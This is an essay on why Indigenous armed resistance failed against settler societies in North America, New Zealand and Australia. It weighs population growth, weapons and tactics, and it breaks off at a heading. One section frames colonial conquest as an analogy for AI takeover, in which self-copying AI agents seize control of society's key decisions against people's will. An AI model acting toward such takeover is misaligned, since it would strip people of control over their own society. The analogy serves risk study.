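# Why Indigenous armed resistance failed against growing settler societies, and what the reasons suggest about AI

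## The four conflicts and the rival explanations

From the 1760s to the end of the nineteenth century, and in parts of Australia for longer, Indigenous peoples in North America, New Zealand and Australia fought colonies of mostly British origin that were spreading over their land. They won many battles, but by about 1900 they had lost most of their territory, and with it most of their power to govern themselves. Historians still disagree about why their resistance failed.

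### Settlers and garrisons

Settler societies won these wars. They are colonies whose newcomers stay, raise families and replace the existing political order, rather than ruling a native majority from above. In a television interview quoted by Jesson (2010) in *Book Review*, the historian James Belich described settlement as "the attempt to reproduce your own society at a distance" and empire as subjugating somebody else's.

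Spanish rule over the Aztec and Inca lands is the standard example of empire in Belich's sense. According to Washington State Magazine's *Resilient Cultures* (2003), Spanish governors replaced the Aztec and Inca rulers but kept the native political structures beneath them, which they relied on to collect tribute and labour and to convert the population. Such a conquest can be brutal, but the conquered people remain the majority, some of their institutions survive, and their rulers depend on their work. A distant government can also recall its soldiers and officials if they are all that holds the colony.

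Settlers mostly wanted the land itself. Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, explains that scholars of settler colonialism base their field on this difference. They hold that ordinary colonialism exploits Indigenous labour, while settler colonialism takes Indigenous land and puts settlers on it. Belich's history of English-speaking settlement adds that permanence depended on the proportion of women among the incomers, a condition that Richards (2010) singles out as vital in a review of the book. Single men may leave a mining camp when the gold runs out, but families are more likely to stay because their children know no other home.

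New Zealand in the 1860s shows what this meant for the losing side. According to *The New Zealand Wars* (O'Malley, 2019), ministers in London cared mainly about how soon they could withdraw their troops, and many of the soldiers, including their commander, Duncan Cameron, had begun to ask why they should fight a war of conquest for the settlers' benefit. If the British presence had consisted only of soldiers, it might have ended when they left. But by 1865 the settlers' own Parliament had taken full responsibility for governing the colony. Māori gained four seats in it after 1868, compared with seventy-two for Pākehā, New Zealanders of European descent. The Native Land Court, which the Crown set up in 1865, turned tribal holdings into individual titles, which set off a wave of land sales. This affected Māori throughout the country, whether or not they had fought.

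Patrick Wolfe, whom many regard as the founder of settler colonial studies, had this kind of continuing process in mind when he wrote that "invasion is a structure not an event", a line that the review essay *On Settler Colonialism* (2019) discusses. J. Kēhaulani Kauanui complains in *A Structure, Not an Event* that scholars cite Wolfe without paying real attention to Indigenous people, and so eliminate them again in their own writing. Her complaint also applies to military history, because an account of these wars that listed only the settlers' strengths would leave out the decisions of Indigenous leaders, some of which mattered a great deal.

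Scholars also dispute what counts as a "settler society". Schayegh reports that most specialists in the field reserve the term for places where settlers became the majority and gained independence, chiefly the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Most historians also include colonies where settlers stayed a privileged minority. Schayegh thinks the narrow definition relies on hindsight, because it admits only the colonies where the settlers' project succeeded. It excludes French Algeria, for example, which most of its roughly one million settlers left around independence in 1962. That is a fair objection, and it also applies to the four conflicts below, which all took place in countries where settlers became the majority. These conflicts can show how resistance failed, but not that it was bound to fail.

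### The conflicts

| Conflict | Main Indigenous peoples | Opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pontiac's War, 1763–66 | Odawa, Potawatomi, Ojibwe, Lenape, Shawnee, Seneca and others | British garrisons and colonial troops | The siege of Detroit failed; the two sides negotiated a peace |
| Tecumseh's confederacy, about 1808–13 | Shawnee leaders with followers from many nations around the Great Lakes | The United States | Tecumseh died in battle and the alliance broke up |
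| New Zealand Wars, 1845–72 | Parts of Ngāpuhi and Ngāti Toa; Te Āti Awa, Waikato, Ngāi Te Rangi and others | British and colonial troops and their Māori allies | The Crown gained control of the country and confiscated over three million acres |
| Australian frontier conflicts, from 1788 into the twentieth century | Several hundred Aboriginal nations, mostly fighting separately | Settlers, British soldiers and colonial police | Settlers took most of the continent without a treaty that the Crown recognised |

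The two North American conflicts belong to one long contest for the Ohio Valley and the lands around it. Thompson Rivers University's *Resistance I*, a textbook chapter on Indigenous history, dates that contest from 1754 to 1814, with a single significant break. In 1763 France gave up its North American mainland colonies in a treaty that no Indigenous nation signed, and British soldiers stayed on in the French forts they had occupied around the Great Lakes. Pontiac laid siege to the fort at Detroit that year, while the Lenape prophet Neolin called on the region's peoples to reject alcohol and European ways. (The chapter describes Pontiac as Potawatomi; historians usually give his nation as Odawa.)

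Pontiac's War is the closest of the four conflicts to a fight against a foreign garrison. The men inside Detroit were soldiers, and most of the colonists who wanted the land were still east of the Appalachian Mountains. The war supports Schayegh's warning that any single phase of settler colonialism can look like ordinary colonialism.

About forty years later two Shawnee brothers, Tecumseh and the prophet Tenskwatawa, took up similar aims against the United States. Tecumseh tried to build a confederacy, an alliance in which Indigenous nations or villages keep their own leaders and are free to leave. After American troops destroyed the brothers' settlement at Prophetstown in 1811, he turned to the British, and he and the British general Isaac Brock fought successfully together early in the War of 1812. Tecumseh died at the Battle of the Thames in October 1813, and his confederacy quickly fell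 apart.

Armed resistance east of the Great Plains continued after this period. Black Hawk led a war in Illinois and Wisconsin in 1832, and the Seminole fought the United States in Florida into the 1850s. Thompson Rivers University therefore overstates when it calls the fighting of this period the last armed resistance in the region. Historians disagree about whether any of the later wars could have changed the outcome.

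*The New Zealand Wars*, by Te Puni Kōkiri, the country's Ministry of Māori Development, distinguishes several bursts of fighting. Fighting broke out in the far north in 1845 and spread to Wellington and Whanganui over the next two years, while Māori still outnumbered settlers in the North Island. From 1860 to 1864 the British Empire fought the Kīngitanga, the Māori King Movement, which several tribes had founded in 1858 to unite Māori and halt land sales. From 1864 to 1872 colonial troops and Māori allies did most of the fighting, against followers of Māori prophets.

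Māori fought on both sides from the start. In the northern war of 1845–46, Hōne Heke and Te Ruki Kawiti of Ngāpuhi fought British troops and other Ngāpuhi under Tāmati Wāka Nene, according to Te Ara, the government's online encyclopedia. Māori who fought beside the British or colonial forces, or stayed neutral, for reasons of their own are known as kūpapa. Some writers have preferred the name "New Zealand civil wars", and one Māori name, te riri Pākehā, means "the white man's anger". According to newzealandwars.co.nz's *Danny’s Overview on Te Papa Website*, most historians treat the wars as a single conflict with interruptions, though they differ over when it began and ended.

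The Australian conflicts can't be treated that way. When the British landed at Sydney in 1788, the continent held several hundred Aboriginal nations speaking about 250 languages, and the frontier took well over a century to cross it. The Dharug were fighting settlers on the Hawkesbury River, just outside Sydney, in the 1790s. Aboriginal Tasmanians fought settlers in the 1820s and early 1830s. The Kalkadoon of north-west Queensland fought in the 1880s, nearly a hundred years after the British landed at Sydney. As late as 1928, police and settlers killed dozens of Aboriginal people around Coniston, in the Northern Territory.

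Aboriginal groups also fought different enemies in different places. Some faced British soldiers, some faced armed stockmen, and others faced the Native Police, mounted units of Aboriginal troopers led by white officers. No leader could surrender on behalf of all Aboriginal people. The Crown never declared war, because it regarded Aboriginal people as its subjects, although governors proclaimed martial law around Bathurst in 1824 and in Tasmania in 1828. These were many local wars, each with its own beginning and end, so an explanation that fits Tasmania in 1830 may not fit Queensland fifty years later.

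### Five explanations of defeat

Historians have offered five main reasons for the defeats:

- Numbers: the settler population grew so fast, through migration and births, that Indigenous peoples could neither match it nor hold their land against it.
- Weapons: settlers and their armies had better guns and artillery, or could get powder, shot and repairs when their opponents could not.
- Supply: settler governments could pay, feed and replace soldiers all year round, whereas Indigenous fighters also had to hunt, plant and harvest for their families.
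- Division: Indigenous peoples fought separately, stayed out, or joined the settlers against old rivals.
- Loss of an outside ally: once a single colonial power controlled a region, Indigenous nations could no longer get arms and bargaining power from its rival.

Disease has no separate entry because it did most of its military damage by reducing Indigenous numbers, killing people who would otherwise have fought, farmed and had children.

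Each explanation is a claim about what would have happened if one factor had been different. Saying that supply decided a war, for example, means that the same people, with the same numbers and guns, might have held out if they could have kept their fighters in the field. General histories seldom separate these claims clearly. NZHistory's *New Zealand Wars*, a New Zealand government guide, credits the settlers' success to "weight of numbers and economic power", and another NZHistory page adds military power. Both descriptions may well be right, but neither shows which advantage the settlers could have done without.

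The explanations also depend on one another. An essay at History News Network describes how European colonists in eastern North America, facing much larger Indigenous populations, used competition for trade to divide them. Division made up for the shortage of settlers, so it might have mattered less in a later period, when settlers were the majority. The same essay objects to "guns, germs and steel", Jared Diamond's formula for European conquest, as a blanket explanation that risks hiding the experiences of particular people and groups. The five reasons carry the same risk unless they are tested against particular wars.

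Another mistake is to assume that whatever lost a battle also lost the war, since the causes can differ. According to NZHistory, 230 Māori defenders at Gate Pā withstood a heavy bombardment and then an assault in April 1864, and the British suffered twice as many casualties as the defenders. Less than two months later the British beat Ngāi Te Rangi, the people who had held Gate Pā, at nearby Te Ranga, and by the end of July the fighting in the district was over. More British soldiers and sailors died at Rangiriri in November 1863 than in any other battle of the New Zealand Wars, but the British won, and the victory opened the Waikato basin to the invaders.

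Even specialist historians disagree about what the 1864 battle of Ōrākau decided. The British besieged a Māori position there after two frontal assaults had failed, and they won. Belich calls the victory their "cruellest disappointment of the entire war", while Chris Pugsley regards the battle as decisive.

Casualty figures do not settle such questions either. James Cowan, an early historian of the wars, estimated that about 2,000 Māori opponents of the Crown died, against 560 British and colonial troops, but NZHistory says he sometimes overstated Māori losses. National totals also do not show how losses varied by district. According to O'Malley, the Waitangi Tribunal, the commission that investigates breaches of the Crown's 1840 treaty with Māori, estimated that fighting between 1865 and 1869 killed about 43 per cent of the adult men of Tūranga, the district around present-day Gisborne.

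A better test of a war is whether each side got what it was fighting for. Most of the peoples in the table wanted to keep their land and govern themselves on it. A people could win many battles and still lose by that test if settlers kept arriving and the people kept losing land. Their opponents could get most of what they wanted without achieving everything they had planned. O'Malley judges that the New Zealand government never achieved the total victory it had hoped for, especially in the Waikato, but eventually asserted control over the whole country.

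### The interest for people who study AI

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence worry most about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of society's key decisions against people's will and in a way people cannot undo. Nothing like it has happened, so they study cases in which an established society lost control to newcomers who were few at first and then grew quickly in number. Colonial conquest, as in these wars, is among the best documented. In an AI takeover, the newcomers would be AI agents, which are AI models that take actions with tools, such as running code, over many steps. Agents would multiply by copying, and the number that could run at once would depend on compute, the hardware and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. The comparison may not be close enough to teach anything, not least because settlers were human beings, who could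 trade with, marry and sign treaties with the people whose land they took.

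## The case for numbers: settler population growth

The simplest explanation of the defeats is that there were too many settlers. Its best-known version is James Belich's account of New Zealand in *The New Zealand Wars* (1986). Belich admired Māori military skill and argued that Māori had repeatedly beaten a larger, professional army, partly because of the modern pā, a fort of trenches and covered bunkers that could survive artillery. Sinclair (1989), in a review of the book, agreed that these victories had few parallels in similar wars.

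Belich argued that the British won "for the same reasons that the Goths beat the Romans: overwhelming numbers", and expressly ruled out better technology and methods. If Belich is right, Māori forces with the skill and guns they had could have held their land against an opponent of their own size. *British Logistics in the New Zealand Wars, 1845-66* (Taylor, 2004) quotes Belich's verdict to dispute it, because Taylor thinks the quality of British supply mattered more.

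### Explosive colonisation

Belich later extended the argument from one colony to the whole English-speaking world. In *Replenishing the Earth* (2009), he attributed the growth in the number of English-speakers, from 12 million in 1780 to 200 million in 1930, to "explosive colonisation". This was his term for the very fast, boom-driven growth of English-speaking settlements in the nineteenth century.

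Several changes started this growth. Ships, canals and wagon roads could carry people and goods in bulk, often using only wind, water and animal power. Emigration, which most people had dreaded, became attractive to millions after about 1815. Once a boom had started, it sustained itself, because new arrivals needed houses, food, tools and transport, and the work of supplying them gave earlier arrivals a living and drew in more people and borrowed money. Settlers "were their own best customers", in a phrase Eric Richards (2010) quotes from the book, and exports such as wool came later. A boom typically collapsed after fifteen to twenty years, and the survivors recovered by selling produce to London or New York.

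Cities grew at the same pace. Belich said in an interview with Huw Richards, *Dynamic, frenzied, vigorous* (2002), that Chicago grew from a handful of people in 1830 to 1.1 million by 1890, as many as Tokyo. He also said that Indigenous peoples had to cope with a society generating "the fastest socioeconomic growth in human history". On this theory, Indigenous peoples could adjust to a few traders, missionaries and farmers, and often profit from them, but a boom brought more newcomers than they could fight or bargain with.

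Eric Richards admired the book's ambition but doubted its logic. He thought the idea that growth caused growth "smacks of tautology", since it doesn't explain what started the growth. He also defended exports as a motive. Any new colony has to build ports and import machinery before it can sell anything, so settlers could have been hoping for exports even if the boom came first. Belich had also said little about Britain's own population, which was growing faster than at any other time in its modern history just as mass emigration began. Richards predicted that economists would find most of the book's hypotheses impossible to verify.

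These objections concern the cause of the growth, and its speed is much better documented. The cause still matters to military history because it determines whether Indigenous fighters could have slowed the growth. War might have ended a boom built on confidence early by frightening off lenders and migrants, but Indigenous fighters could not have relieved the crowding in British towns and villages that pushed people to emigrate.

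### The populations

Settler governments counted their own people fairly carefully because taxes and seats in parliament depended on the counts. They seldom counted Indigenous people, and the United States census left most of them out by law. The settler figures below come from censuses and colonial returns, except for the earliest New Zealand and Australian ones, which are approximate.

| Place | Year | Settlers | Indigenous people |
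|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio and Indiana | 1800 | Ohio 45,365; Indiana 5,641 | Perhaps 10,000–20,000 (disputed estimate) |
| | 1810 | Ohio 230,760; Indiana 24,520 | No reliable figure |
| | 1820 | Ohio 581,434; Indiana 147,178 | No reliable figure |
| New Zealand | 1840 | About 2,000 | 70,000–90,000 (disputed estimate) |
| | 1858 | About 59,000 | 56,049 counted; about 59,000 after correction |
| | 1874 | About 300,000 | About 47,000 counted |
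| Australia | 1788 | About 1,000 | 300,000 to 1 million or more (disputed estimate) |
| | About 1850 | About 405,000 | No reliable figure |
| | 1861 | About 1.15 million | About 180,000 (disputed estimate, at the low end) |

In 1800 neither Ohio nor Indiana had its present borders, and the Indiana figure covers a territory that stretched west to the Mississippi. The Māori figure for 1858 comes from the 1857–58 census. O'Malley reports it along with the demographers' correction for people the counters missed. The Australian estimates for 1788 differ so widely partly because scholars disagree about how many people smallpox killed before any settler had seen them.

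In New Zealand, Māori and settlers were about equal in number when the wars of the 1860s began, according to *Soldiers, Scouts & Spies*, a military history of the conflict. But Māori still had a majority in the North Island, where the fighting took place, because nearly all of them lived there and about two in five settlers lived in the South Island. Sixteen years later, Māori made up less than a seventh of the country's population.

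### Doubling times

Doubling time, the time a quantity growing at a steady rate takes to double, puts these places on a common scale. Suppose a population grows at a constant rate r, from P₁ at the start to P₂ after t years. Then

P₂ = P₁ · e^(rt), so r = ln(P₂/P₁) / t

where ln is the natural logarithm. The population has doubled when e^(rT) = 2, which happens at T = ln 2 / r. Substituting for r gives

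T = t · ln 2 / ln(P₂/P₁)

For Ohio between 1800 and 1810, P₂/P₁ is 230,760 / 45,365, or 5.09, and its logarithm is 1.63. The doubling time is 10 × 0.693 / 1.63, or about 4.3 years. For New Zealand between 1840 and 1858, P₂/P₁ is 59,000 / 2,000, or 29.5, and its logarithm is 3.38. The doubling time is 18 × 0.693 / 3.38, or about 3.7 years.

New Zealand's doubling time depends on a small and uncertain starting number. If 3,000 settlers had been there in 1840, it would be 4.2 years. A recession in the mid-1840s also cut immigration for a time, so growth was far from steady. After 1858 New Zealand's settler population took about seven years to double, and Australia's averaged about the same from 1788 to 1861. In the 2002 interview Belich said a society like the American Midwest could grow fivefold in twenty years, a doubling time of 8.6 years. Ohio's population grew fivefold in ten years.

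No population can grow that fast through births. The English economist Thomas Malthus estimated that people with plenty of land could double their numbers in twenty-five years by having children. A settler society could grow faster because migrants also arrived from overseas or, in Ohio's case, from east of the mountains. Indigenous peoples had no such outside population to draw on, so they could not have kept pace even with perfect health and large families.

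### Battle deaths and new arrivals

Māori never came close to winning by attrition, which means inflicting losses faster than an enemy can replace them. James Cowan counted 560 British and colonial dead in all the fighting from 1845 to 1872, and O'Malley notes that Cowan listed another 1,050 wounded. Te Ara gives about the same number of deaths and adds about 250 among kūpapa, but says that all such figures are uncertain.

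Immigration far exceeded military deaths. An Encyclopaedia of New Zealand's *Principal Migration Movements* (1966) records 132,225 arrivals and 45,301 departures in the five years from 1860 to 1864, a net gain of 86,924 people, or about 17,400 a year. At that rate, the colony gained as many people in twelve days as the British and colonial forces lost in twenty-seven years. If the kūpapa dead are included, the figure is seventeen days.

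British losses in single battles were also small compared with immigration. A list of engagements in Cowan's *The New Zealand Wars* (1922) gives 47 British dead even at Rangiriri, and immigration added an average of 48 people a day to the colony in the early 1860s.

This comparison needs some care because gold caused much of the surge, and most of the immigrants went to the South Island, far from the war. Te Ara's *History of immigration* reports that 14,000 people were on a single goldfield in Otago by December 1861, and that in the early stages about nine in ten of the newcomers were unmarried. Many soon left. Net immigration fell to under 6,000 a year in the second half of the decade, although five weeks of immigration at that rate would still have made up for all the deaths. The figures measure how much loss the colony could absorb, but most of the dead were soldiers of the British army,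 which found its replacements in Britain.

Settlers kept coming to New Zealand during the fighting. Te Ara's *Annual gross and net migration to New Zealand, 1840–70* attributes the increase in the early 1860s to both the gold rushes and the wars. The colonial government brought in men to fight and then to farm, so the war added to the settler population.

Māori losses were heavier, and nobody arrived to replace them. Cowan's estimate of about 2,250 Māori dead, counting Māori on both sides, comes to 4 per cent of the population in the 1857–58 census. The worst-hit districts lost far more. O'Malley reports that at least 71 Māori, about 4.7 per cent of the district's people, died in one week in November 1865 at Waerenga-a-Hika, near Gisborne. The same share of the 172,000 settlers counted in the 1864 census would have been about 8,000 people.

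### Disease and lost land

As settler numbers rose, Indigenous numbers fell, mostly from causes other than battle. Europeans and their animals brought measles, influenza, whooping cough and tuberculosis to peoples who had never been exposed to them. Venereal infections also made some women infertile. Smallpox broke out around Sydney in 1789, little more than a year after the first British settlers arrived. Aboriginal survivors told Governor Arthur Phillip that it had killed half the people in the area.

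Historians agree that disease killed a great many Indigenous people but disagree about how much of the defeat it explains. In *Ecological Imperialism* (1986), Alfred Crosby treated disease as a leading cause, along with European livestock and plants. David Jones objected in *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003) that a lack of immunity explains too little by itself, because hunger, flight and war made the same infections much deadlier. If Jones is right, historians can't treat disease and land loss as separate causes.

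His view has considerable merit. In Australia, sheep and cattle ate the plants and fouled the waterholes that Aboriginal people depended on, and hungry people crowded into camps where infections spread. The area of land Māori owned halved between 1860 and 1891, through sales as well as confiscation, and poverty held back any recovery in health. In Ohio, however, much of the decline came from people leaving rather than dying, as Shawnee, Lenape and other families moved west when treaties opened their land to settlers.

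The decline could be steep even without battle. The Māori population of the Gisborne district fell by more than a third, from an estimated 2,400 in 1847 to 1,500 in 1860, according to O'Malley, and the wars did not reach the district until 1865. Both figures are rough, and some people may have moved away.

A rough calculation suggests that immigration was enough to produce a settler majority in the country as a whole, even without the effects of disease and land loss on the Māori population. If there were 80,000 Māori in 1840 and their numbers had never fallen, the 300,000 settlers in 1874 would still have outnumbered them by nearly four to one. If Māori had instead doubled every twenty-five years, Malthus's rate, there would have been about 205,000 of them by 1874, still fewer than the settlers.

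The North Island was a closer case, with only about 110,000 settlers in 1874. A steady Māori population would have been a very large minority there, and a growing one a clear majority. The decline in Māori numbers therefore mattered most where Māori were fighting.

If Australia's Aboriginal population had held steady after 1788, the date when settlers outnumbered it would depend on which estimate for that year is right. If it was 300,000, settlers would have passed it in the late 1840s. If it was 750,000, Aboriginal people would have remained the majority until the gold rushes of the 1850s, long after they had in fact lost most of the south-east. We can also learn little from totals for a whole continent about what happened at a particular river or sheep station, where each side might number a few dozen.

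### Soldiers and settlers

New Zealand is a difficult case for the numbers view, because most of the troops came from the British army, not the settler population. Sinclair described the conflict as one between imperial forces and some of the Māori tribes. The army had about 12,000 full-time soldiers there, out of 18,000 men mobilised in all, and very few settlers born in New Zealand were old enough to fight. The regiments that invaded the Waikato in 1863 came largely from other parts of the Empire. They came because the governor, George Grey, had asked for them. According to NZ On Screen's *The New Zealand Wars 3* (1998), he invented plots and conspiracies to convince London to send more men and ships.

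The resulting imbalance was real. Belich, presenting the television series *The New Zealand Wars*, compared the 18,000 troops of 1864 with a Māori population of little more than 50,000 men, women and children. New World Encyclopedia's *New Zealand land wars* puts the largest Māori force at about 5,000. Its members had to go home regularly to tend their crops.

That supports Belich's 1986 verdict about armies, but it gives much less support to a theory about settlers. By 1864 the colony had about three settlers for every Māori, but most settlers lived in the South Island, far from the fighting, and British numerical superiority in the Waikato came mainly from the regiments. The "overwhelming numbers" there depended on ministers in London, who chose to send soldiers and could have chosen otherwise.

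Even the army's size is a poor guide to its fighting strength. Taylor cites Belich's calculation that by October 1863, 80 per cent of the men under Duncan Cameron were guarding convoys, patrolling or doing other work behind the front, which left only a fifth free to join an attack.

A campaign in 1868 is a better test of what the settlers could do alone, because Britain had begun withdrawing its troops two years earlier. The colony now had more than 200,000 settlers. At Te Ngutu o te Manu, in southern Taranaki, the Māori leader Titokowaru "virtually destroyed" the government's only remaining field force, according to Sinclair. The units he had not beaten mutinied or went home. For a time the settlers' huge advantage in population was almost useless, because the government could not turn it into soldiers who would stay and fight. Titokowaru's campaign collapsed only when his own men deserted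 him, apparently over his affair with another chief's wife.

A defender of the numbers view can reply that settlers contributed most away from the battlefield, for example by paying taxes. The colony's Parliament authorised a war loan of £3 million in 1863, and lenders would hardly have trusted a colony of 2,000 people to repay that much. Even so, the war left the colonial government deep in debt.

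Settlers also served as part-time troops. *Lessons from History*, an account of New Zealand's early military supply, says Parliament passed a Militia Act in 1858 and then ordered equipment from a London outfitter. Militia and volunteers fought alongside the regiments in the 1860s, and the government recruited more men from the goldfields and Australia by promising them farms.

The objection about imperial troops hardly applies to North America, where settlers made up most of the armies. The force that defeated Tecumseh at the Thames in 1813 was mainly mounted volunteers from Kentucky, a state with about 400,000 people. Their numbers also gave settlers political power. Under the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, a territory with 60,000 free inhabitants could become a state, with its own votes in Congress. Indiana passed that number in an 1815 count and joined the Union in 1816. Its settlers then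 helped make federal policy towards the peoples whose land they wanted.

The case for numbers is strongest on permanent occupation. An army can drive people off their land, but they can return unless someone else settles there. New Zealand's settler government lost its only field force to Titokowaru in 1868, but it had time to raise another because the towns, farms and taxpayers behind it were still there. The last British regiment left New Zealand in 1870. In 1874, according to An Encyclopaedia of New Zealand, immigration added 38,106 people to the colony, equal to about four-fifths of the Māori population.

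## The case for weapons: the Australian frontier and the Māori forts

Settler numbers do not easily explain what the Queensland Native Police did, because the force was small. Pagels (2024), who studied its guns and ammunition, puts its average strength between 1871 and 1890 at about 115 Aboriginal troopers, in a colony more than eight times the size of Great Britain. The troopers had rifles, and most of the people they attacked had spears.

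The weapons explanation is strongest for Australia, where few Aboriginal fighters used guns. If the explanation is right, the same people in the same numbers might have kept much more of their land with guns as good as the settlers'. New Zealand is harder to explain this way than anywhere else, because Māori forts held out against some of the heaviest artillery the British could bring.

### Muskets against spears

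Until the 1860s most soldiers and settlers in Australia used muzzle-loading guns such as the army's Brown Bess musket. The Brown Bess was a smoothbore, with no grooves in its barrel to spin the ball and keep it on course, so even a good shot often missed a single person at 100 yards. To reload, the user had to pour in powder, ram down a ball and prime the lock.

| Weapon | Useful range against one person | Rate of fire | Main drawback |
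|---|---|---|---|
| Thrown spear | About 50 yards, or more by some accounts | As fast as the thrower could pick up another | Victims often survived |
| Brown Bess musket | Under 100 yards | Up to three shots a minute | Slow to reload, and unreliable in the wet |
| Snider–Enfield carbine (Queensland, from 1870) | Several hundred yards | About ten shots a minute | Needed factory-made cartridges |

*Frontier Conflict in Van Diemen's Land* (Clements 2013), a doctoral thesis on the fighting in Tasmania, describes the Brown Bess musket as inaccurate and cumbersome. Few colonists could reload as fast as a trained soldier, and Tasmania's damp climate often spoiled the powder. George Washington Walker, a Quaker who visited the island, reported that Aboriginal men could throw a spear fifty to a hundred yards and rarely missed. He may have overstated the longer distance.

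A warrior could throw a second spear before a trooper had reloaded, as Pagels points out, but a bullet did more damage. Tasmanian spears had no barbs or stone points, and a man hit in the arm or leg usually lived. Attackers therefore often killed the wounded with waddies, wooden clubs about sixty centimetres long.

Aboriginal Tasmanians also had guns, which they took from settlers' huts, and some could shoot and maintain them well. Yet Clements found only two reports of Aboriginal people carrying guns in a fight with colonists, and no mention of anyone firing in either. He thinks they found spears more practical. They could make a spear from local timber, whereas a musket was useless without powder. If he is right, more muskets would have made little difference to the Tasmanian war.

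The military historian John Connor reached a similar conclusion about the mainland in *The Australian Frontier Wars 1788–1838* (2002). According to Ryan's review of the book, *New Perspectives on the Frontier Wars*, Connor found that Aboriginal tactics overcame British muskets in the early decades. Connor's examples include Pemulwuy, an Aboriginal leader who harassed and evaded British troops near Sydney in 1795. Soldiers on foot could not catch people who knew the country and did not need to stand and fight.

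### Raids, decoys and terrain

Aboriginal fighters mostly attacked the crops and livestock that settlers needed to stay on the land. On the Hawkesbury they carried off or burned maize, and further inland they speared sheep and cattle or drove them away. Manera, who reviewed Connor's book for the Australian War Memorial, calls the fighting around the early farming towns economic warfare. A small farmer who lost his crop might have to leave even if nobody had hurt him.

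In Tasmania, warriors timed their raids to avoid the settlers' guns. Clements writes that they sometimes watched a hut for days and attacked in parties of ten to twenty once the armed men had gone. Sometimes a few men drew people out of a house by lighting a fire in the bush, or by making a false attack and running, while others robbed and burned the empty building. In one such raid at Norfolk Plains in 1830, a third group meanwhile killed more than a hundred sheep.

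Warriors hid spare spears under rocks and in other caches so that a band could rearm quickly after losing its weapons. A band could lose many at once. In 1829, one party of attackers found 49 spears and over a hundred waddies in a camp.

Ray Kerkhove's *How They Fought: Indigenous Tactics and Weaponry of Australia's Frontier Wars* is the fullest study of such methods on the mainland. According to Stephen Gapps's review for Professional Historians Australia (2023), Kerkhove found many reports of warriors marching in formation, wearing feathers to show their role or rank, and fighting in units with separate tasks. The book also examines how they used terrain. In 1843, for example, warriors under Multuggerah blocked the steep road to the Darling Downs, west of Brisbane, and rolled boulders down on the settlers who pursued them.

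Gapps goes further in his own book, *Uprising*. He describes a coordinated military front of more than twenty Aboriginal nations between 1838 and 1844, reaching from Port Phillip (now Melbourne) to Moreton Bay (now Brisbane). Norman (2025), who reviewed the book, notes that this contradicts most histories. Manera, for example, thought that clashes in Australia were seldom coordinated and less intense than the Māori or Zulu wars. Attacks may have occurred in many places at once because Aboriginal nations planned them, or because settlers took sheep into many districts in the same few years. Evidence of messages or agreed dates would help show whether the attacks were planned.

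### Horses

Connor thinks the balance changed in 1825, when soldiers in New South Wales received horses. As Ryan summarises his argument, mounted men with Aboriginal guides could follow a group over long distances and attack it with impunity. Soldiers on foot had usually lost the trail or arrived too late.

His main example is Major James Nunn's expedition of 1838. Nunn's Mounted Police pursued a large group of Kamilaroi people across the Liverpool Plains, north-west of Sydney, and massacred many of them at Waterloo Creek. Connor believes the massacre allowed settlers to tighten their hold on the Gwydir River and push further north. But drought and a fall in wool prices drove them off many of their new stations in the early 1840s.

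The guns had changed little since 1788, so Connor's argument is about mobility. Horses let the British bring their guns within range of people who had been able to avoid them.

### The Black War in Tasmania

The British fought the Black War in Tasmania, from 1824 to 1831, with muskets but few horses. Clements counts at least 450 colonists killed or wounded, and estimates that colonists killed about 600 Aboriginal people. University of Queensland Press's page for his later book, *The Black War*, gives nearly 200 British and 1,000 Aboriginal deaths. The higher Aboriginal figure may include people who died in fighting between Aboriginal bands.

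Clements found that Aboriginal parties attacked huts in daylight, while colonists attacked Aboriginal camps at night or at dawn. The colonists climbed a hill to look for smoke, crept up on the camp in the dark and usually waited for enough light to aim.

One attack near Tooms Lake in December 1828 followed this pattern. Overnight, soldiers of the 40th Regiment and two constables got as close as they could to a camp of about twenty people. At daybreak somebody in the camp saw them and raised the alarm, and the soldiers fired, then fired again. The official report recorded ten dead, but a corporal later testified that he had heard the soldiers boast of killing sixteen.

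Most attacks were less successful. Dogs barked, someone stumbled in the undergrowth, or the powder was damp. The attackers usually had time for only one shot before people scattered, and then they rushed in with bayonets or used their muskets as clubs. Even so, of the 436 Aboriginal casualties Clements found in the records, 145 definitely came from campfire ambushes, and he suspects many others did too.

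The musket helped here because a volley of small shot could hit several sleeping people before they could run, but the attackers relied mainly on surprise. Clements believes that the colonists' numbers gave them an insurmountable advantage, but that their tactics won the war.

Guns probably did as much damage by making ordinary life dangerous. According to Clements, by about 1827 the great majority of colonists thought it right to shoot Aboriginal people on sight. Hunting near the farms became so risky that bands began raiding huts for the flour, sugar and potatoes they now needed to survive. At night they had to choose between freezing and lighting a fire that might give them away.

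Pursuing these bands was exhausting and mostly futile. From 1828 the government sent out roving parties of soldiers and convicts for up to eighteen days at a time. They marched as far as 30 or 40 miles in a day with heavy rations, wore out their boots and sometimes got lost for days. Civilian parties gained little by catching anyone, because the government had promised them rewards based on how long they served.

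In October 1830 Governor George Arthur began a much larger operation, the Black Line. About 2,000 soldiers, convicts and settlers formed a human chain across the settled districts and tried to drive the remaining Aboriginal people towards a peninsula in the south-east. In about seven weeks they captured two people and killed two, and Manera calls the operation a "spectacular failure".

Connor argues that a small mounted force could have harassed the bands into negotiating at much lower cost. Ryan reports that the colonial government had refused to pay for one and then overspent its budget on the Line. Clements agrees that horses might have changed the course of the war significantly if they had been cheaper and more common. A committee of settlers and officials had recommended mounted police in March 1830, seven months before the Line set out.

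The Line might have failed even with horses, because very few people were left to catch. On the last day of 1831 the remaining fighters in the east and their families, 26 people in all, gave themselves up to George Augustus Robinson, a government envoy who travelled with Aboriginal companions. After seven years of killing, hunger and disease, they agreed to leave their country on terms the government didn't keep.

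### Breech-loading rifles in Queensland

The best evidence that firepower mattered comes from Queensland after 1870, when the Native Police began using the Snider–Enfield carbine. It was a breech-loader, loaded at the rear of the barrel with a single cartridge that held both powder and bullet, so a trooper could reload it quickly, without standing up, and in wet weather. Its barrel was rifled with spiral grooves that spun the bullet, and Pagels cites a claim from the time that it could hit its mark at more than 500 yards.

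Archaeologists recovered 488 pieces of ammunition from three Native Police camps, and Snider cartridges were the largest identifiable group. The older double-barrelled carbines remained in use because a rider could fire twice before reloading. A typical detachment had four to fifteen troopers, whom the government recruited from other parts of the colony. They drilled regularly, and many had hunted since childhood.

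Pagels argues that the police and their opponents were more evenly matched before 1870. Afterwards, a detachment could kill from far beyond the reach of a spear. Officers called such attacks "dispersals", a word that hid how many people died.

### The dead in Queensland

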